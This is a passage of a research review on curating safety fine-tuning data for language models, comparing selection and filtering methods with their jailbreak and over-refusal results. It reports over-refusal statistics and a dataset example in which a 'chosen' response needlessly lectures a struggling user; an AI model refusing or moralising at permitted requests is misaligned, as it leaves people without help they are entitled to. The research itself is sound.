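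Developers also disagree about which risk categories to include. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* leaves out professional advice on health and law because models rarely block such requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* includes unqualified professional advice, and counted 42.3% of its models' responses in that category as harmful after ordinary DPO. A curator using the first list would miss this weakness. The same dataset can also look balanced under one taxonomy and skewed under another, as WildChat did in the TRIDENT comparison.

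Most taxonomies describe what a request is about, so entropy over the categories doesn't reveal which languages a dataset covers. A set with equal categories could be entirely in English. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) studies safety training for Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, and describes preference training for safety as underexplored where data is scarce. Adding language quotas is difficult with a small dataset, because splitting 1,000 examples evenly across 14 categories and ten languages leaves about seven for each combination. Translation could add missing languages but not missing cultural content, since a translated prompt still describes the scams, slurs and laws of the place it came from. Some topics that differ between countries never enter the dataset, such as the political questions that Wang and colleagues left out.

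Equal shares also imply that all categories matter equally. Ji and colleagues label harms in PKU-SafeRLHF with three levels of severity, which a curator could use as weights. If terrorism had a weight of 3 and insults a weight of 1, they would get 75% and 25% of the examples instead of half each. But severity is a poor guide on its own, because a model may already refuse the worst requests reliably and need more examples of milder ones.

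### Evidence on the weakest category

Models can be far safer in some categories than in others. *aiXamine* (2026) compared results across 215 categories, including topics, types of attack and programming languages. In its jailbreak tests, a model's best and worst categories were 47 points apart on average.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* provides the most detailed evidence linking these gaps to training data. The study used ordinary DPO to train three models that had 8 to 9 billion parameters and no safety guardrails, and sorted both the training and test prompts into categories.

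| Category | Share of training prompts (%) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 7.1 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 51.8 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 32.6 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 36.2 |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1 | 19.3 |
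| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Categories with less than 5% of the training prompts had a harmful response rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for larger categories. Excluding the vague "other" category lowers the second rate to 13.8%. But the models gave no harmful responses about child sexual abuse, the rarest category, and they did slightly worse on illegal activity than on adult content, even though illegal activity had more than ten times as many training prompts.

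These figures show a correlation, and the rare categories may be harder. The paper's method, which trains on the same kind of data in order of difficulty, reduced the two rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. Every category improved except one that was already at zero, so better training can help rare categories without changing their shares of the data. The rare categories were still about 1.7 times as likely to get a harmful response, compared with 1.8 times under ordinary DPO.

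Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, found a weakness in one category that its share of the training data could not explain. They used 68 prompts from each of 66 categories to test several models trained on preference data. Adult content was the most serious weakness, although the training data had about as many examples of it as of other categories, their labels were no worse, and the original model had not been especially bad at handling it. Tran and colleagues suggest that some categories are harder to align than others and that training on one may affect another. The only model that was safe in every category was less helpful than the model it started from.

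Some protection also carries over to categories that are missing from the training data. The guard model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did about as well on three of four risk topics when its developers removed all examples of those topics from training. The method in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which filters harmful text out of fine-tuning data, still protected against privacy harms when its developers built it without privacy examples. But both systems only have to recognize harm, so a model that has to write the answers may benefit less.

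A direct test would change only the category shares, keep the number and quality of examples the same, and measure the unsafe rate in the weakest category. None of these experiments does this, though the quota experiment by Pham and colleagues comes close; its results are averages over all categories. The case for strictly equal shares is therefore weak. The results for child sexual abuse and adult content suggest that curators should first measure the unsafe rate in each category, then add examples to the categories where it is high, even those that already have their full share.

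## Choosing a subset that is both good and varied

Selection algorithms weigh an example's own score against the variety it adds to the rest of the set. This is meant to avoid both the hundreds of versions of the same request that a curator may end up with by keeping only the highest-scoring examples and the many bad answers that may get in when selecting only for variety.

### Sorting by score and skipping near-copies

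The simplest algorithm ranks the pool by score and then skips repeats. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, used it for general instruction data and called their method DEITA. They gave each example one score for the complexity of the request and another for the quality of the answer, multiplied the two, and sorted the pool by the product. The algorithm goes down the list and adds each example unless its embedding is too similar to that of an example it has already selected. It stops when the set is full. (The published rule keeps an example if its "distance" from the nearest selected one is below 0.9, which only makes sense if the number is a similarity.)

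DEITA selected 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on them scored 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 5.84 for 6,000 examples chosen at random. Sorting by complexity alone gave 6.27, and sorting by quality alone gave 6.19. A DEITA selection of 3,000 examples did about as well as the full pool, and performance eventually fell as the selection grew.

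For safety data, this algorithm has a weakness that a small example makes clear. Suppose a curator wants three of these five examples:

| Example | Score | Highest similarity to an example above it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card theft | 9.5 | – |
| Credit card theft, reworded | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| Fake charity | 9.0 | 0.70 |
| Phishing email | 8.8 | 0.70 |
| Self-harm | 7.0 | 0.20 |

DEITA takes the first example, skips the reworded copy, takes the next two and stops before reaching the self-harm example. The similarity check blocks near-copies but doesn't favor examples that are more different, so it treats a similarity of 0.20 the same as one of 0.89. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Diversify and Conquer* that a diversity check has limited effect if it comes after the ranking.

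### Sampling from clusters

K-means clustering starts with the whole pool instead. The curator chooses a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm places K centers among the embeddings. It assigns each example to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing. The curator then draws examples from every cluster.

Yang and colleagues, who proposed NovelSum, drew the same number of examples from each cluster. Yu and colleagues drew from each cluster in proportion to its size. This choice matters a great deal for rare risks. Suppose 950 examples form a fraud cluster, 50 form a self-harm cluster, and 100 are to be selected. Equal allocation selects 50 from each cluster, while proportional allocation selects 95 fraud examples and 5 self-harm examples, which is what a random sample would contain on average.

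Yu and colleagues selected 10,000 of 196,000 general instructions in several ways and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each selection.

| Selection method | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| K-center | 42.7 |
| Random | 43.8 |
| DEITA | 45.0 |
| K-means, random draws | 45.2 |
| K-means, draws weighted by quality | 46.2 |

The last method uses the same kind of quality scores as DEITA, so the gain of 1.2 points probably comes from clustering before using the scores. K-center, which did worse than random selection, picks centers so that no example is very far from one. It can therefore select an outlier that represents little of the pool, which may explain the poor result.

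*Clustering and Ranking* (2024) mixes the two approaches. It takes the highest-scoring examples overall and adds the best few from each cluster. In the five-example pool, taking the top two overall plus the best from a fraud cluster and a self-harm cluster would include the self-harm example, but also both versions of the credit card request unless the curator had removed near-copies first.

More recent results cast doubt on whether the scores are needed. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five scores that measure how difficult an example is for the model. On three question-answering datasets, random selection often matched or beat them. Selecting for difficulty had concentrated on small parts of the data. The more a subset's distribution over clusters differed from the full dataset's, the less accurate the resulting model tended to be, with rank correlations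 between −0.71 and −0.90.

Pandia and colleagues next grouped the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and drew one example from each. This worked about as well as random selection on the question-answering data, which is uniform enough for a random sample to represent it well. They also tried it on 50,000 examples from the much more varied Tulu 3 collection. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5% of these, chosen by clustering, scored 62.6 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for all the data. On programming, clustering scored lower than random selection at 5% (31.8 to 36.5) and higher at 25% (40.2 to 37.5), but it never matched the full data (45.9).

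Choosing the hardest example in each cluster instead of a random one didn't improve the model and sometimes made it worse. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that quality weights helped, because difficulty and quality are different.

In these experiments, coverage means how closely the subset resembles the pool, which may not be what a safety curator wants. If the pool has almost no examples about self-harm, the subset that resembles it most closely will also have almost none.

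### Greedy coverage with safety features

To build Less is Safer (LIS), a dataset of 2,400 examples, Li and colleagues used an algorithm designed instead to cover as many safety-related features as possible, however rare they are in the pool.

To find these features, the team ran prompts through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a public sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. They compared how often each feature was active in safety prompts and in the general instructions of the Alpaca dataset. If p_safe and p_gen are the shares of prompts that activate a feature, its score is the difference in log-odds:

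score = log(p_safe / (1 − p_safe)) − log(p_gen / (1 − p_gen))

A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. Suppose a feature for biological weapons is active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones, while a feature for question words is active in 60% and 50%. The plain difference is larger for question words, at 10 percentage points versus 1.9. The log-odds score is higher for weapons, at 3.0 versus 0.4, because for rare features it reflects how many times more common the feature is in safety prompts.

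This refinement has little effect in practice because LIS counts every feature with a positive score as safety-related. The score is positive whenever p_safe is larger than p_gen, so comparing the plain percentages would select the same features. LIS uses the size of the score only to break ties between prompts.

The cutoff is also loose. Of the 77,291 features active in TRIDENT-Edge, the source of the harmful prompts, 54,390 counted as safety-related. The highest scores went to features for subjects such as biological weapons and pornography, and the lowest to punctuation and programming syntax. But the team judged that ten of the top 50 had nothing to do with safety, including one for pedicures. When they had a language model label features from written descriptions instead, it labeled only 14% of the 54,390 as safety-related.

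The algorithm then builds the set greedily, which means that it makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back. At each step it picks the prompt with the highest value of

gain = safety features not yet covered / number of words

Take three prompts:

| Prompt | Words | Safety features | Gain at the start | Gain after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Fraud, banking, deception, law | 0.40 | – |
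| B | 60 | Twelve, including fraud and banking | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| C | 8 | Fraud, banking, weapons | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The algorithm picks A first. Because A already covers two of C's three features, C then falls from second place to last, and the algorithm picks B next.

Without the division by length, B would have come first. A plain count favors long prompts, which in safety data are often jailbreaks. Training on a set full of jailbreaks would teach the model little about short, direct requests. In TRIDENT-Edge, the prompt ranked eighth is a 17-word question about whether the user will get away with corporate fraud and which legal loopholes would help. Almost every word adds something. The prompt ranked 18,773rd is a 212-word request for an algorithm that would justify violent protests, and it repeats the request three times.

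A greedy algorithm that picks the prompt with the most new features at each step is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many features as the best possible subset of the same size. LIS loses this guarantee because of the division, since its budget limits the number of prompts rather than the number of words.

### Five ways to choose 1,200 prompts

Li and colleagues compared five strategies by selecting 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core with each one and fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had no earlier safety training. Averaging their results over three tests with plain harmful requests and three with jailbreaks gives these unsafe rates:

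| Strategy | Plain requests (%) | Jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.4 | 21.8 |
| Fewest features | 3.7 | 22.7 |
| K-means | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Most new features | 6.5 | 15.4 |
| Most new features per word | 3.0 | 14.7 |

Counting features without dividing by length made the model much better at resisting jailbreaks, but on plain requests it did worse than a model trained on randomly selected data. Dividing by length gave the lowest average in both columns.

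K-means barely improved on random selection. Li and colleagues suggest that it picks typical members of each cluster, while their rule selects unusual prompts. The k-means clusters may also reflect a prompt's topic more than its danger.

Selecting for the fewest features gave almost the same result as random selection. If coverage alone explained the winning rule's advantage, minimizing it should have done clearly worse. Part of the advantage may therefore come from something else the rule favors, such as short prompts that state the harm directly. A comparison with the 1,200 shortest prompts would help settle this.

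### LIS against much larger datasets

For the finished dataset, the team selected 1,200 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge and added the 1,200 harmless look-alikes described earlier. A professional safety reviewer checked 200 of the look-alikes and approved 91%. Using identical training settings, the team then compared LIS with TRIDENT, WildJailbreak, and random subsets of both that were the same size as LIS.

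In the table below, "safe" is the average share of harmful prompts that received a safe response, and "answered" is the average share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model did not refuse. F1 combines them as 2 × safe × answered / (safe + answered), so it is high only when both are high.

| Training data | Llama: safe (%) | Answered (%) | F1 | Qwen: safe (%) | Answered (%) | F1 |
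|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 97.7 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 94.9 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 96.9 | 52.2 | 67.8 | 95.8 | 64.7 | 77.3 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 82.3 | 63.2 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 66.8 | 76.6 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 98.0 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 97.3 | 59.7 | 74.0 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 97.5 | 49.3 | 65.5 | 96.1 | 62.6 | 75.8 |
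| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 89.3 | 71.5 | 79.4 | 89.9 | 71.5 | 79.7 |

LIS had the highest F1 with both models, even though the team had selected its prompts using features from a Llama model only. But both models gave unsafe answers to more harmful prompts after training on LIS than after training on random TRIDENT-Edge prompts (4.4% vs. 2.3% for Llama, 9.7% vs. 5.1% for Qwen). They also refused fewer of the harmless look-alikes after training on LIS (28% vs. 52% for Llama, 16% vs. 35% for Qwen).

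This trade-off comes mainly from the look-alikes, since TRIDENT has none. In the earlier experiment with separate halves of LIS, harmful prompts alone gave an F1 of 60.3, compared with 77.0 for look-alikes alone.

The harmful half can be compared with the random TRIDENT-Edge subset because both contain the same number of prompts from the same source. Training on the selected prompts gave 97.9% safe responses, compared with 97.7% for the random ones, and led to slightly more over-refusal. Careful selection made almost no difference here, although it clearly did in the experiment with five strategies. That experiment used half as many prompts and a learning rate one-tenth as high, so the model had more room to improve. With 2,400 prompts and stronger training, even a random selection brought the model close to the maximum score.

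The comparison with WildJailbreak is fairer in one respect, because that dataset also contains look-alikes. LIS still came out ahead, but its lead in the Llama model depends on FalseReject, one of the five over-refusal tests. The model refused 10.5% of FalseReject's harmless prompts after training on LIS and 48.7% after training on WildJailbreak. FalseReject inspired the method for writing LIS's look-alikes, so the test probably favors LIS. On XSTest, the refusal rates were 34.8% for LIS and 6.4% for WildJailbreak. Without FalseReject, WildJailbreak would lead in the Llama model, with an F1 of 82.4 compared with 79.5 for LIS, but LIS would still lead in the Qwen model. The WildJailbreak training also left out the general instructions that the dataset's developers mix in.

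The team chose 2,400 examples based on smaller tests. As they increased the number of harmful prompts, the unsafe rate on other TRIDENT-Edge prompts fell from 2.75% at 600 to 1.00% at 1,000, 0.85% at 1,200 and 0.70% at 1,800. Adding 1,200 look-alikes to 1,200 harmful prompts cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4% but raised the unsafe rate to 1.10%. These rates are much lower than in the main comparison because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

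The exact list of safety features seems to matter little for safety. Selecting prompts with the features that the language model had labeled left safety almost unchanged in both models but increased over-refusal, especially in Llama, where the share of look-alikes answered fell from 72.3% to 60.9%. Retraining the autoencoder on a mixture of safety and general text raised the F1 slightly in Qwen and lowered it in Llama.

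### Rewarding strong, unlike examples with a determinant

The LIS selection rule doesn't include a quality score, while determinant selection combines quality and variety in a single number. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, used determinant selection to choose sentences for summaries of news articles, where each sentence should be important and no two should repeat each other.

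Every example i has a strength, q_i, and every pair has a similarity, K_ij, which is 1 for identical examples. These go into a table of numbers, the matrix L, with the entries

L_ij = q_i × q_j × K_ij

For two examples, L has q₁² and q₂² on its diagonal and q₁q₂K in the other two cells. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal cells minus the product of the other two:

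det L = q₁²q₂² − (q₁q₂K)² = q₁²q₂²(1 − K²)

Suppose the algorithm has selected an example with a strength of 1 and can add one of two others:

| Candidate | Strength | Similarity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 2 | 0.9 | 1 × 4 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.76 |
| Distinct example | 1 | 0.1 | 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.99 |

The distinct example is chosen, even though the near-copy is twice as strong. The near-copy would need a strength of about 2.3 to be chosen instead. An exact copy could never be chosen, because 1 − K² would be zero.

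Geometrically, each example is an arrow whose length is its strength and whose direction represents its content. The determinant is the square of the area that two arrows span, or of the volume that three or more span. Longer arrows span more, and so do arrows that point in different directions.

The same separation works for any number of examples. Row i of the matrix contains the factor q_i in every cell, and so does column i. Taking these factors out leaves the matrix of similarities, K, so

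log det L = 2(log q₁ + log q₂ + …) + log det K

The part in brackets grows with the strength of the examples. log det K is 0 when the examples are all completely different from one another, and falls toward negative infinity as any two become identical. Maximizing the sum therefore favors examples that are strong and different from one another.

A determinant can also detect redundancy that pairwise checks miss. Suppose two selected examples, one about bank fraud and one about blackmail, have a similarity of 0. A third example combines the two crimes and has a similarity of 0.7 to each. DEITA would accept it because both similarities are below its threshold of 0.9. But det K for the three is 1 − 0.7² − 0.7² = 0.02, close to the 0 that an exact copy would give, because the first two examples together contain almost everything in the third.

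Finding the best subset exactly is impractical for a large pool, so these methods also choose greedily, adding the example that raises log det L the most. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, describe this as feasible for several hundred thousand examples. They added a weight, λ, that shifts the balance between the two terms:

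objective = λ(log q₁ + log q₂ + …) + (1 − λ) log det K

They selected 10,000 of 50,000 examples from Alpaca, which is repetitive, and from UltraChat, which is more varied. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each selection and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Selection method | Alpaca (%) | UltraChat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 57 |
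| Diversity only | 26 | 58 |
| Longest answers | 39 | 64 |
| Longest answers and diversity | 41 | 64 |

Selecting for diversity helped in the repetitive pool but had almost no effect in the varied one. Selecting for length helped far more, though Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, so the test exaggerates the advantage.

### DOG-DPO

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, applied determinant selection to safety preference pairs. They combined five datasets:

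| Dataset | Pairs |
|---|---|
| CValues (English version) | 130,575 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,870 |
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness part) | 42,484 |
| Egida (jailbreaks) | 6,410 |
| Safer-Instruct (hate speech and self-harm) | 5,721 |

From these 259,000 or so pairs, they selected 30,000, or 11.6%.

For each pair, the method feeds the chosen and rejected responses to the model, averages the model's internal activity over each, and subtracts the rejected average from the chosen one. It represents the pair by this difference, which is the direction in which training on the pair would push the model. Two pairs about unrelated crimes may push the model in the same direction, for instance from complying to refusing, which would make them partly redundant.

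These differences have thousands of dimensions, so the method keeps only the 50 directions along which pairs in the largest dataset vary most, and then adds directions that those 50 miss for each of the other datasets. It represents each pair as a list of its squared positions along these directions. Two pairs are similar if their lists are close. A pair's strength is the length of its list as a vector, so a pair is strong if its two responses differ greatly along these directions. The method reduces the influence of pairs that are unusual for their dataset, to avoid selecting noise.

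The greedy rule adds the pair with the highest value of

θ × strength + (1 − θ) × increase in log det L

with θ set to 0.1. The researchers used the selections to train a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They compared the method with k-means, DEITA, a reward model and LASER, which combines quality scores with sampling from groups. They also included SDPO, which first runs a trial round of DPO to find unstable examples. The figures below are attack success rates averaged over four tests.

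| Training pairs | Gemma, 10,000 (%) | Gemma, 30,000 (%) | Llama, 10,000 (%) | Llama, 30,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.1 | 30.8 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| DEITA | 32.4 | 32.4 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| Reward model | 32.6 | 28.4 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| K-means | 28.7 | 25.2 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| LASER | 26.8 | 23.5 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| DOG-DPO without the diversity term | 27.3 | 23.1 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| DOG-DPO | 23.5 | 22.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
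| SDPO | 25.6 | 21.1 | 6.4 | 8.4 |

Before training, the rates were 38.5% for Gemma and 25.4% for Llama. DOG-DPO beat every method that doesn't need a trial run of training. DEITA, designed for general instructions, was hardly better than random selection and sometimes worse.

In a comparison of the two versions of DOG-DPO, the diversity term lowered the attack success rate by 3.8 points in Gemma and 4.8 in Llama with 10,000 pairs. With 30,000 pairs, it lowered the rate by only 0.3 and 0.5 points.

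Zhang and colleagues also varied θ with a budget of 30,000. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 barely changed the result on WildJailbreak and improved the results on HarmBench. Higher values made every result worse. At θ = 1, which ranks pairs by strength alone, the attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 25.5% on WildJailbreak and from 2.9% to 21.4% on AutoDAN. The researchers explain that the strongest pairs are all easy in the same way, with an obvious contrast between the two responses, so the model learns little that helps against more elaborate attacks. Strength is part of the matrix L, so even θ = 0 does not select for diversity alone.

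DOG-DPO without the diversity term also ranks pairs by strength, but it gets a good result instead of this collapse. It calculates two strengths for each pair, one for the main directions and one for the extra directions of the pair's dataset, and rescales both within each dataset. This probably stops one dataset from taking most of the places in the subset, which would itself be a simple form of diversity.

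For a third model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the team trained only a small set of added parameters. AutoDAN attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time after DOG-DPO, compared with 6.5% after random selection, 7.7% after k-means and 24.4% after DEITA. On WildJailbreak, the rates for the same four methods were 3.5%, 7.0%, 5.5% and 21.0%, respectively. SDPO cut both rates to zero, but the resulting model also refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

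Training on all 259,000 pairs still gave the best results in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its attack success rate was 2.3%, compared with 3.4% for DOG-DPO, and it scored 63.8% rather than 58.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. The smaller Gemma model did better on the selected 30,000 pairs, with an attack success rate of 22.8%, compared with 25.6% on the full data. Needless refusals changed little with either dataset. The Llama model refused 12.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts before training, 15.7% after DOG-DPO and 16.3% after training on everything. MMLU scores barely changed. Selecting and training took about 1.9 hours for this model, compared with 12.9 hours of training on the full data.

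### Quality against diversity

Neither LIS nor DOG-DPO checks whether an answer is correct. LIS relies on earlier filters for this, and its selection rule would give an extremely high score to a prompt that lists ten crimes in ten words, even if nobody would ever write it. In DOG-DPO, "quality" means the size of the contrast between two responses. The method squares each position, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves the numbers for the 50 main directions unchanged, and a mislabeled pair can look as strong as a correct one.

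In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes that their thinking has become chaotic and their decisions keep turning out badly. The rejected response suggests stimulating activities such as extreme sports and gambling. The chosen response refuses to support "this kind of negative and dangerous behavior" and encourages the user to respect the law. The two responses differ sharply, but a good judge would not want a model to learn the chosen one.

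In LIS, one prompt is enough to cover a feature, so a second prompt about forged passports gets no credit for that feature, even if the model needs several examples to learn the right response. A determinant reduces the value of similar examples gradually, so the second prompt can still be selected if it is good enough or different enough from the first.

In both projects, variety mattered most when training was limited. LIS's selection rule had a clear advantage with 1,200 prompts and light training, but almost none with 2,400 prompts and stronger training. The diversity term in DOG-DPO helped about ten times as much with 10,000 pairs as with 30,000. Pham and colleagues saw the same pattern with category quotas, probably because small random samples are more likely to miss rare risks. A large random set could still miss some rare risks without changing these averages much.

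None of these safety experiments tests a correctness grade combined with a diversity rule against each used alone. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that, for general instructions, quality-weighted sampling from clusters beat both random sampling from the same clusters and DEITA's ranking. A curator could do something similar with safety data by using a judge to remove wrong answers and then running greedy coverage or determinant selection on the rest. As with STAR-1's balancing rule, though, neither method could restore a category if the judge had removed all its examples.

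*Cure-SFT* (2026) offers a way around this for general instructions by handling redundancy and defects separately. It first thins out repetitive examples, then has stronger models sort the rest into good, useless and fixable, and repairs the fixable ones. With 10% of the data, it beat training on the full set. In a safety dataset, the reply to the user with chaotic thoughts would be a good candidate for repair, because the request is worth keeping and only the answer needs replacing.

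## Filtering preference pairs

A preference pair can be a bad training example even if a judge finds nothing wrong with either response. DPO trains a model on the difference between the chosen response and the rejected one. If they differ mainly in length or tone, the model learns to write longer or politer answers. If the labels are swapped, it learns to prefer the worse answer. "Chosen" can also mean "less harmful" in one dataset and "more helpful" in another, and a curator who merges the two can easily miss this.

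### What "chosen" means in two popular datasets

For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Sandeep Kumar, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav audited 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4o-mini label every response as safe or unsafe.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge labeled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In one pair, a user asks how to hide a license plate to get free gas. The chosen response recommends putting the plate in the trunk, while the rejected one is only a question about whether anything would help. In HH-RLHF, the judge labeled 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. In one pair, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response begins with "Sure", and the rejected one is a polite refusal.

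Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted. That is true of the license plate example, but the audit's own totals imply that such pairs are rare:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | HH-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8 | 85.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3 | 1.8 |

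Most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs compare two harmful responses, so they contain no example of a good answer. Most HH-RLHF pairs compare two safe responses. Many of these safe pairs may come from ordinary requests, because HH-RLHF mixes comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 6,962 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 3,969 from HH-RLHF. They released the combined 10,931 pairs as PiKacHHU.

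These figures depend on one judge and its policy, which covers only four kinds of harm. To check the judge, two of the researchers labeled 200 model responses without seeing its labels, and theirs matched on 93%. Of the 100 responses that the judge had labeled safe, they considered 13 unsafe, but they disagreed with only one of its 100 "unsafe" labels. The true share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF may therefore be higher than 82.2%, and PiKacHHU probably still contains some. Filtering with another judge would have kept a different set. Llama Guard 2's labels matched the researchers' on 84.5% of the responses, and Claude Sonnet 5's on 82%.

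The audit doesn't show how much the cleaning helped, because Kumar and colleagues didn't compare PiKacHHU with the unfiltered pairs. They did train two models on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, about four times as many as in PiKacHHU. After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful responses to 72% and 59% of test prompts, compared with 22% and 38% after training on PiKacHHU. Noisier labels may be one reason, and greater repetition another, since the BeaverTails pairs came from only 4,617 prompts.

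Training on large, unfiltered datasets can still help. In their DOG-DPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues report safety gains from training on all available pairs.

### Threshold and gap filters

Two simple filters deal with these problems. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, use both to prepare data for small safety updates to existing models. Let S(y) be a risk score, with lower values for safer responses, and let y_w and y_l be the chosen and rejected responses (the "winner" and the "loser"). They keep a pair if

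S(y_w) < τ_winner and |S(y_l) − S(y_w)| > τ_margin

The first condition is an absolute safety threshold for the chosen response. The second requires a minimum gap between the two. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the minimum gap is 0.4:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Risk scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Detailed instructions | 0.1 and 0.9 | Kept |
| Vague instructions | Detailed instructions | 0.5 and 0.95 | Removed by the threshold |
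| Refusal | Another refusal | 0.05 and 0.1 | Removed by the gap |

The threshold would remove most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the gap would remove most in HH-RLHF.

The formula uses the absolute difference in risk, so a low minimum gap could let through pairs whose labels are the wrong way round. If the minimum were only 0.2, for example, a pair with a risk of 0.25 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one would pass both filters. Using S(y_l) − S(y_w) without the absolute value excludes such pairs.

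Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe how both filters work in the development of a family of Japanese language models. After SFT, they sampled four responses to each prompt from the model itself. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them, with higher scores for better responses. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response the rejected one, subject to these limits:

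| Type of prompt | Scale | Chosen response | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 to 5 | Above 3 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 1 to 10 | Above 6 | 2 |

They also removed pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer an answer for its length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this left 154,561 pairs, of which only 1,193 came from the safety prompts.

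The safety limits are looser than the rule behind PiKacHHU. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 passes, even though both responses are fairly safe. This may be because four answers from the same model often resemble one another, so requiring a larger gap would leave fewer pairs.

Sampling responses only from the model also removes the prompts that the model handles worst. If all four responses to a prompt are unsafe, none scores above 3, and the filter drops the prompt. A curator can keep these prompts by getting a better answer from another source, or by showing the model a written safety policy, as Wu and colleagues do in PolicyAlign.

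### How many pairs to remove

PiKacHHU's rule removed 88% of the pairs, but Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) got their best results in *SAFER* by removing only 4% of theirs. They trained two reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset, WildGuardMix.

To find bad pairs, they split the reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder. They looked for features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety. This left 32 features, some more active in chosen responses ("safe" features) and others in rejected ones ("unsafe" features). For each response, they calculated

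Φ = activity of safe features − activity of unsafe features

and then scored each pair:

score = Φ(chosen) / length of chosen − Φ(rejected) / length of rejected

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a Φ of 20, and the rejected response has 50 tokens and a Φ of −15. The score is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, so the features support the label. A negative score suggests that the rejected response is safer. The team removed the lowest-scoring pairs, retrained the reward models and tested how often they preferred the safer of two answers.

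| Pairs removed (%) | 1 billion, lowest scores (%) | 1 billion, random (%) | 3 billion, lowest scores (%) | 3 billion, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 2 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| 6 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| 8 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

Shi and colleagues argue that scores peak at 4% because stricter filtering discards rare boundary cases, which help the model generalize. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The peak is small, and random removal alone shifted the scores by up to about a point. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for 8%. The evidence is stronger for removing the lowest-scoring pairs than for 4% as the best amount.

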